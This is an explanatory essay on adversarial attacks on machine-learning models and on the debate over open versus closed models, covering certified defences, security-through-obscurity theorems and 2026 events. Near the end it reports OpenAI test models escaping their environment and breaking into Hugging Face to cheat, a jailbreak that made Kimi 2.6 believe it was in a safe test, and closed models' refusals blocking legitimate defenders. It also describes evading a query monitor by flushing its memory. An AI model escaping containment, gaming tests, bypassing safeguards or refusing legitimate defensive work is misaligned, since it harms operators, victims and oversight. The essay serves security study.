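Randomised smoothing also uses random noise, but it comes with a proof. The operator adds different random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise has a standard deviation of σ on every pixel value. A theorem that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 gives the certified radius, a distance within which no change to the image can alter the result:

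R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB is the probability that it gets the second most common. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. R limits the length of the change, ‖δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

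If an attacker moves the image by a distance ‖δ‖, its noisy copies move by the same amount. When ‖δ‖ is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily, so the vote can change only slightly. At worst, pA falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) and pB rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). These worst-case values are equal when ‖δ‖ = R.

Take σ = 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, with pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, so

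R ≈ 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

An attacker's change of length 0.3 could lower pA from 90% to 75% and raise pB from 10% to 25%, but the label would stay the same.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the weights and σ. Only the random draws have to stay secret, and the operator makes new ones for every image. Averaging does not help the attacker here, because the theorem is already about the average result.

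A radius of 0.64 is small for a photograph, though. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 produces a change of length about 12.2, 19 times the radius. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, the guarantee covers less than half a brightness step per value. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see.

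Using more copies increases the radius only slightly. If all 100,000 copies received the same label, the operator could be 99.9% confident that pA was at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9. To reach 12.2 with the same vote, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range, and the noise would hide the picture completely. Even noise with σ = 0.5 hides enough detail to reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

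Voting over 1,000 copies of each image also means that a service checking a million images a day has to run its model a billion times. The theorem guarantees only that the label will stay the same, and that label may be wrong. It gives no useful protection against rotation, cropping or stickers, which usually change the pixel values by far more than R.

### Must a defence withstand full knowledge?

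One reason to test defences against an attacker who knows everything is that secrets leak. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues against making this the standard test, but two of its examples support doing so. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, left source code and passwords on a badly configured server, and anyone who found them could have downloaded information about its models. Proofpoint, an email security company, put its spam model's outputs in the headers of scanned emails. Researchers sent many emails, trained a surrogate model on the outputs and used it to evade the filter.

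The record of failed defences is another reason to give evaluators full access. Designers tend to test a defence against the attacks it was built to stop, but an attacker can succeed with a single attack they didn't plan for. With full access, evaluators can find the weakness before a real attacker does. They also don't have to guess how skilled or patient that attacker will be, or how much a future AI agent could do.

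Eykholt and colleagues reply that only a nearly perfect model could meet this standard, and that the standard leaves out the system around the model. A real service can record queries, limit them, close accounts and call in a person. The usual test excludes these measures, on the grounds that a knowledgeable attacker can get round them. All 31 defences against adversarial examples in IBM's widely used testing software either change the model or filter its inputs. In 2023, two major security conferences published 21 papers on such attacks and only four on defences. Eykholt and colleagues fear that excessive demands discourage people from developing useful protections.

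They also argue that researchers accept unrealistic attacks too easily. One attack from 2023 shows how hospital staff could look at a patient's records without alerting a model that searches for suspicious access. It assumes that a doctor or nurse has obtained the model and knows about many other people's requests. The attacker makes additional requests as cover. All of these escaped detection when the attacker had the whole access log, and 25% did when the attacker had only part of it. Even 30% of the log would be about 24,700 requests a week, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Someone in the IT department might know more, but could probably bypass the model.

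Real attackers often use simpler methods. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of phishing websites in which the attackers blurred or cropped images and misspelled words, and none used a published adversarial attack. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of people who stream pay-per-view boxing matches illegally and evade automatic detection by cropping the video or filming a television screen.

Eykholt and colleagues added a monitor to a CIFAR-10 classifier, using a version of Blacklight that stored the last 50 queries. The monitor stopped 76 of 100 Square attacks on an ordinary classifier and 87 of 100 on one with adversarial training. The two defences reinforced each other because attacks on the more robust model took longer, which gave the monitor more chances to detect them.

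In the same experiment, an attacker who sent enough ordinary images between attack queries to clear the monitor's memory succeeded almost every time. Square needed about 15 rounds, so sending 50 extra images between rounds would add about 700 images and cost roughly a dollar at the query prices given earlier. The attacker would have to guess the size of the memory, and a wrong guess could raise an alarm. The monitor raised no false alarms on more than 117,000 pictures of landmarks, though Blacklight did much worse on video frames in Li, Zhang and colleagues' test.

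Part of the disagreement is about whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who can study an attack before responding has a large advantage, because they can train a model on examples of it. PubDef uses this advantage against attacks from public models. A defender who has to publish a model and leave it unchanged must withstand every attack invented later. Full-knowledge tests are therefore essential for open-weight and on-device models, whose users can study them in private. For a closed service, these tests measure how much protection would remain after a leak, while a test through the customer's interface measures the protection it has now. Kerckhoffs's principle applies to the interface test too, so the testers should know how the monitoring works, and the operator should withhold only secrets that it could quickly replace.

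## Who gains more from openness, attackers or defenders?

Openness makes flaws easier to find for both attackers and defenders. A theorem from 2002 shows that the two effects cancel out if flaws are independent and developers fix each one as soon as anyone finds it. Ordinary software meets these conditions only roughly, and the errors of machine-learning models hardly meet them, because finding an error seldom lets a developer remove it. Publishing a model's weights therefore tends to help its attackers more than its defenders. Defenders can still gain a lot from using an open model as a tool, as the model-sharing site Hugging Face did after a break-in in July 2026.

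### Anderson's theorem

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson derives the theorem from a model that engineers use to predict how software becomes more reliable with testing. He was writing about source code, and in his usage, open and closed systems differ only in how hard it is to find and fix a flaw.

If testers try inputs at random, flaw i is still undiscovered after t hours with probability e^(−Eᵢt), where Eᵢ is larger for flaws that are easier to trigger. The easy flaws disappear first, so each further hour of testing achieves less than the last. After long testing, the remaining flaws together cause failures at a rate of about

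K/t,

where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Doubling the testing time halves the failure rate.

Suppose that people without the source code take λ times as long to find a flaw. If the testers had the code and the attackers do not, the attackers find flaws at a rate of K/(λt), so secrecy makes the system λ times safer. But if the testers had no code either, their t hours of testing achieved only as much as t/λ hours with it. An attacker with the code would then find flaws at a rate of K/(t/λ) = λK/t. An attacker without it is λ times slower, so λ cancels and the rate is K/t again.

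Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. With λ = 5, K = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing, the formula gives these results.

| Who has the source code | Average time for an attacker to find a flaw |
|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 50,000 hours |
| Neither | 10,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 2,000 hours |

The last row describes a leak from a company that had relied on outsiders to test its product without the code.

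Anderson argues that a company's own access to the code does not put it fully in the second row, because outside testers usually do far more of the work. Suppose 50 employees test a program for 1,000 hours each, then 20,000 customers do the same without the code, and λ is as high as 100. The employees contribute 50,000 hours, and the customers' 20 million hours are equivalent to another 200,000 hours with the code. An attacker without the code then needs 100 × 250,000 = 25 million hours to find a flaw. If everyone had the code, an attacker would need about 20 million hours, so secrecy makes the product only about 25% safer even though it makes each flaw 100 times harder to find.

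The theorem assumes that a system has many independent flaws, that testers find them at random, and that developers fix them at once. Anderson did not expect real systems to behave like this. He compared his theorem with a result in economics that, under ideal conditions, all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount. In practice, small changes in auction rules have cost some governments fortunes. Such a theorem is useful because it shows where to look for differences.

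Open and closed systems differ in how quickly their flaws are repaired. Anderson mentions that IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them, and that most network attacks of his day used flaws for which a patch already existed. Testers also vary in skill and motivation. Windows and the open-source system GNU/Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so it should have been that much more reliable if only testing time mattered. Anderson suspected that GNU/Linux had made up the difference through better code or more effective testing.

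### A race to find the same flaw

Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, in *The Mathematics of Obscurity*, count people instead of hours. In their simplest model, a program has e flaws, and each of a attackers gets one look at it, with a probability p of finding any particular flaw. The attackers succeed if one of them finds one flaw, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − ep)^a.

If a system has three flaws and each of ten attackers independently has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw, the chance that at least one attacker finds a flaw is 26%. If secrecy makes each flaw five times harder to find, the 1% falls to 0.2% and the attackers' overall chance falls to 6%.

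The defenders have to find every flaw. If there are d of them, and each finds a particular flaw with probability q, their chance is

e! · Σᵢ C(d, i) · q^(d−i) · (1 − eq)^i · S(d−i, e), for i from 0 to d − e.

Here i is the number of defenders who find nothing, and C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose those defenders. S(d−i, e) is the number of ways to divide the remaining d−i defenders into e groups, and e! is the number of ways to match the groups with the flaws. With three flaws and q = 0.01, ten defenders have a 0.06% chance of finding them all. With 100 defenders, the chance is 25%, roughly the same as the chance that ten attackers find at least one.

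Härtig and colleagues consider this version too crude, because nobody has to find every flaw in a single attempt. Defenders only have to find each one before the attackers do. In the fuller model, everyone gets one try per step, which the researchers compare to a day, and whichever group finds a flaw first wins it. Attackers win ties, since a fix takes time to reach users. The chance that at least one attacker finds a given flaw on a given day is p̂ = 1 − (1 − p)^a, and for the defenders it is q̂ = 1 − (1 − q)^d. The defenders find the flaw first with probability

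q̂(1 − p̂) / [q̂(1 − p̂) + p̂].

This would be only 1 − p̂ even if the defenders were certain to find the flaw on the first day (q̂ = 1). With e flaws, the limit is (1 − p̂)^e, and adding defenders cannot raise it. The table applies these formulas to the same three flaws and ten attackers, with q = 0.01 throughout.

| System | Defenders | Chance of finding all three flaws first |
|---|---|---|
| Open, p = 0.01 | 100 | 63% |
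| Open, p = 0.01 | Unlimited | 74% |
| Closed, p = 0.002 | 10 | 56% |
| Closed, p = 0.002 | 20 | 73% |
| Closed, p = 0.002 | Unlimited | 94% |

A company with ten defenders would do better to open its program if that attracted 90 more, but a company with 20 would be better off keeping its program closed, because even an unlimited number of volunteers would add only one percentage point.

Härtig and colleagues worked through an example of a million-line program with 15 security flaws and 500 attackers. For a 90% chance of finding every flaw before the attackers did, an open project needed 124,176 defenders. A closed project, whose attackers were one-tenth as effective as its defenders, needed 7,360. With more skilled people on both sides, the open project's chance could not exceed 69%. They concluded that only obscurity could help in such a case.

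That conclusion depends heavily on the length of a step, because the limit is the chance that the attackers find nothing in the first step. If defenders could react within an hour instead of a day, the limit for the three flaws in the open system would rise from 74% to about 99%. The model also leaves out friendly outsiders who test a closed program without its code, whose testing made secrecy almost worthless in Anderson's calculation.

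### When hiding a defence works

Peter Swire, in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, looks at what attackers can learn. Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may well catch the first intruder on the path. But anyone who gets past it will avoid it the next time and can tell others where it is. Hiding a defence therefore works best under three conditions:

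- Attackers get one attempt, or very few.
- They learn little from each attempt.
- They cannot pass on what they learn.

Software usually fails all three. Suppose a program has twelve ways in, and its designer has rigged eleven to freeze the program permanently. Someone with one copy has an 11 in 12 chance of losing it, but someone with a dozen copies can try every way in and publish the one that works. The same is true of an on-device model, because its owner can test it as often as they like and share the result with everyone who has the same phone or car.

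Attackers learn less about a defence that detects them without visibly reacting. Blacklight compares each query with earlier ones and rejects those that look suspicious, but the attack called OARS uses the rejections to learn how to evade it. An operator who accepted the suspicious queries and quietly passed the account to an investigator would reveal much less, though the attack might succeed before anyone intervened.

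Swire also notes that, over time, repeated attacks on a public design give its makers a reason to improve it, and that outsiders may know more about its weaknesses than the makers do. But publishing a flaw that nobody can repair only tells more people how to exploit it.

### Why a model's errors are different

Many errors in machine-learning models are of this kind. When a tester finds an adversarial example, the developer can add it to the training data, but a vast number of similar ones remain. Anderson's failure rate falls with t only because each discovery leads to a repair. If testing removed no errors, attackers with the weights would find them at some constant rate c, and attackers without the weights at c/λ, however long anyone had tested. The λ would not cancel, so secrecy would still slow attackers by the full factor of λ.

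The race model also suggests that defenders are unlikely to succeed by removing flaws one at a time. With 1,000 flaws instead of three, even the closed system's limit falls to about one in 500 million. Developers need methods that deal with many flaws at once, such as adversarial training, or safeguards outside the machine-learning model.

Anderson's condition of independence fails too, since separately trained models share many errors. Shared errors can help either side. Anderson describes how the processors that protect cash-machine PINs went almost unexamined for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. On the other hand, most reported flaws in operating systems at the time involved one kind of memory error, so defenders could build tools against the whole class. PubDef similarly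 trains image classifiers against a few transfer attacks, which helps them resist many others.

Shared errors also mean that an operator does not control its own λ. If a similar model is public, an attacker can develop attacks on it, so keeping the target's weights secret gives less protection, as Jia and colleagues showed with transfer attacks.

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot meet the condition of fixing flaws immediately, because old copies stay in use and attackers who use the model as a tool have no reason to update.

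Defenders gain from openness indirectly. Researchers need models they can run and inspect to invent general defences and expose bad ones, and closed operators can then use what they learn. Researchers can do this work without every developer publishing its latest model, as long as some models are open.

### What outside auditors can find

Outsiders can discover a lot about a model without its weights. In 2021, the organisers of a contest challenged people to disguise ten phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, so that seven closed detectors would accept them. The contestants saw only each detector's estimate of the probability that a page was fraudulent. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winning team of two people used 320 queries and took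 42 days, while the third-placed team, a single person, used 608 queries and took 12 days. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of how hard an audit or an attack is.

Mindgard also got past Kimi 2.6's refusals without changing the model's weights. CBS News reports that a researcher interfered with the model's built-in instructions and got it to respond as if it were running in a safe test environment. The exercise took a week. The model then produced dangerous material with little further prompting, which worried Mindgard more than the initial failure.

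Auditors who can only send queries cannot find a signature-based backdoor or retrain a model to measure what it could then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In ordinary software, the database program Interbase contained a backdoor account for years, and people discovered it soon after the project published its code, according to Härtig and colleagues.

These cases involve different systems and auditors, so they cannot be used to measure how much access to the weights adds. They also do not show that a developer has to publish the weights to get a thorough audit, because it can share them in confidence with chosen testers. But the developer then chooses the testers, and Anderson warns that evaluators paid by a vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than rivals or ambitious students. In the early 1990s, for example, students in Germany worked hard to break Sky TV's encryption after the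 company scrambled the channel that showed *Star Trek*.

### How recorded attackers work

Access to a model's weights gives attackers an advantage, but it matters less if they do not use the weights. When Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of adversarial examples outside the laboratory, a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

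The researchers then examined pages from a commercial phishing detector that used several image classifiers. In July 2022, the detector had marked 9,174 of hundreds of thousands of pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to evade it. The attackers had changed the style of the impersonated company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. On six pages, they had left out both the name and the logo. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades without needing to compute a model's gradients.

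Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain how the attackers made the pages. The sample also contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A successful gradient attack could make the detector accept a page with high confidence, and that page would never reach an analyst. The study is therefore stronger evidence that simple methods work than that gradient attacks are rare.

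Cost may be why attackers prefer the cheap methods. In a 2022 public discussion, the head of AI at the security company Sophos said that building a tool to produce many different attacks without an obvious common pattern costs more than calculating an adversarial example. AI agents can now do some of this engineering, so attackers may change their methods.

Real services also give attackers less information than most experiments do. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook's defence against spam looks first for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour. It examines the content only after those checks, with the kind of image classifier that researchers usually attack. A spammer whose post disappears normally cannot tell which layer caught it. An attacker who had the classifier's weights would still have to get past the other layers.

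In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), the security technologist Bruce Schneier expects most attackers to target the ordinary software around a model. Researchers have made a plastic turtle that a classifier mistakes for a gun, but someone who broke into the computer could swap the labels "turtle" and "gun". Schneier bases his prediction on the history of encryption, where attackers usually bypass the mathematics. He sees a limit to the comparison, because sending a misleading image to a model uses the system as its operator intended. That is safer for the attacker than breaking into a computer and may be easier to repeat at scale.

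If Schneier is right, Anderson's theorem is more useful for machine-learning systems than the behaviour of their models suggests. Developers can repair a faulty file loader or a badly configured server, and people who have the code can help find the fault.

### The Hugging Face breach

With language models, the debate about openness is mostly about attackers who use a model to attack something else. Attackers and defenders can both use a capable model to look for flaws in software. In testimony to the US House of Representatives in June 2026, Google (2026) said that software exploits were the most common way in among the break-ins it had observed. It added that attackers did not need the most advanced models, because they had found flaws with older ones by building specialised software around them.

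A month later, AI models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing one of its most powerful models together with a more advanced, unreleased one. The models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for information that would help them cheat in the test. Hugging Face did not know at first who was responsible.

Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* quotes Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning, as saying that the models' safeguards "couldn't determine that we were trying to defend versus attacking". The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), and contained the attack quickly. Because they ran the model on their own computers,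 the attacker's data, including the passwords and keys in it, did not leave the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and prepare such a model before they need it.

Openness clearly helped the defenders here, and it gave the attacker nothing, since the attacker was a closed developer's own system. But the defenders' obstacle was the closed models' refusals, which an operator can lift for customers it trusts. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI afterwards brought Hugging Face into a programme that does this. The article also quotes an analyst, Shrenik Kothari, who favours such controlled access over removing safeguards. However, a company under attack may not have time to apply, a small one may not qualify, and any company using the programme would have to send sensitive evidence to an outside service.

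Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London argued in the same article that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers still have capable models. His argument is strongest where such models are already public, and weaker as a reason to publish a model more capable than any attackers can now obtain.

### The public dispute over open weights

On 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, technology companies published an open letter supporting open-weight models. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, which organised the letter, eventually listed more than 270 signatories. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not sign.

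In the open letter published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories accept that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their main security argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. They also argue that outsiders can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. They warn, in a passage quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), that closed models can fail without outsiders noticing and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

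Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His greatest worry was that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful models, which they could do without publishing anything. His second was misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open-weight models might carry a higher risk of misuse because their developers cannot easily restrict, monitor or withdraw them (also reported in IT-Online's *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights*, 2026). But he pointed out that a ban on American businesses would not stop criminals from downloading the models.

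Amodei rejected the claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite was at least as likely. He also doubted that wide access generally favours defenders. The Indian Express article *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* quotes his biological example, in which a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. He called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

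Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia, a prominent signatory, sells the chips people need to run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, report that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of lobbying against Chinese competitors to protect its business, an accusation Amodei denied.

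The letter's argument conflicts less with Amodei's than it seems to, because its main example is computer security and his is biology. Anderson's theorem applies only if defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it. A software company can sometimes issue a patch within hours, though users may be slow to install it. The human immune system has no equivalent of a quick patch, and a vaccine must be tested, manufactured and distributed. The case for giving attackers and defenders the same model is therefore much stronger for software than for biology.

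Even for software, the evidence was unsettled in the autumn of 2026. Because Anthropic's Claude Mythos was skilled at hacking, some commentators had predicted a disaster if criminals obtained it. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become open-weight in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had since reached the same level, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release.

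A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period in which the software industry would have to make expensive changes to how it works. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability but not catastrophe.

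Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. Lambert, discussing the experiment, notes that an attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page, and that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. This is a reason for caution about counts of vulnerabilities, but the need to lure victims offers limited reassurance, since criminals already know how to do that.

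Defenders report most of the flaws they find and attackers keep theirs quiet, so a rise in disclosures doesn't show which side is winning. Anderson predicted a similar surge when a company gives its source code to outside testers. The product would at first seem less reliable, and staff would have to fix many more bugs before it seemed as reliable as before. Capable models may be having this effect on much of the world's software at once. Lambert cites a report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were already under strain, and he expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.
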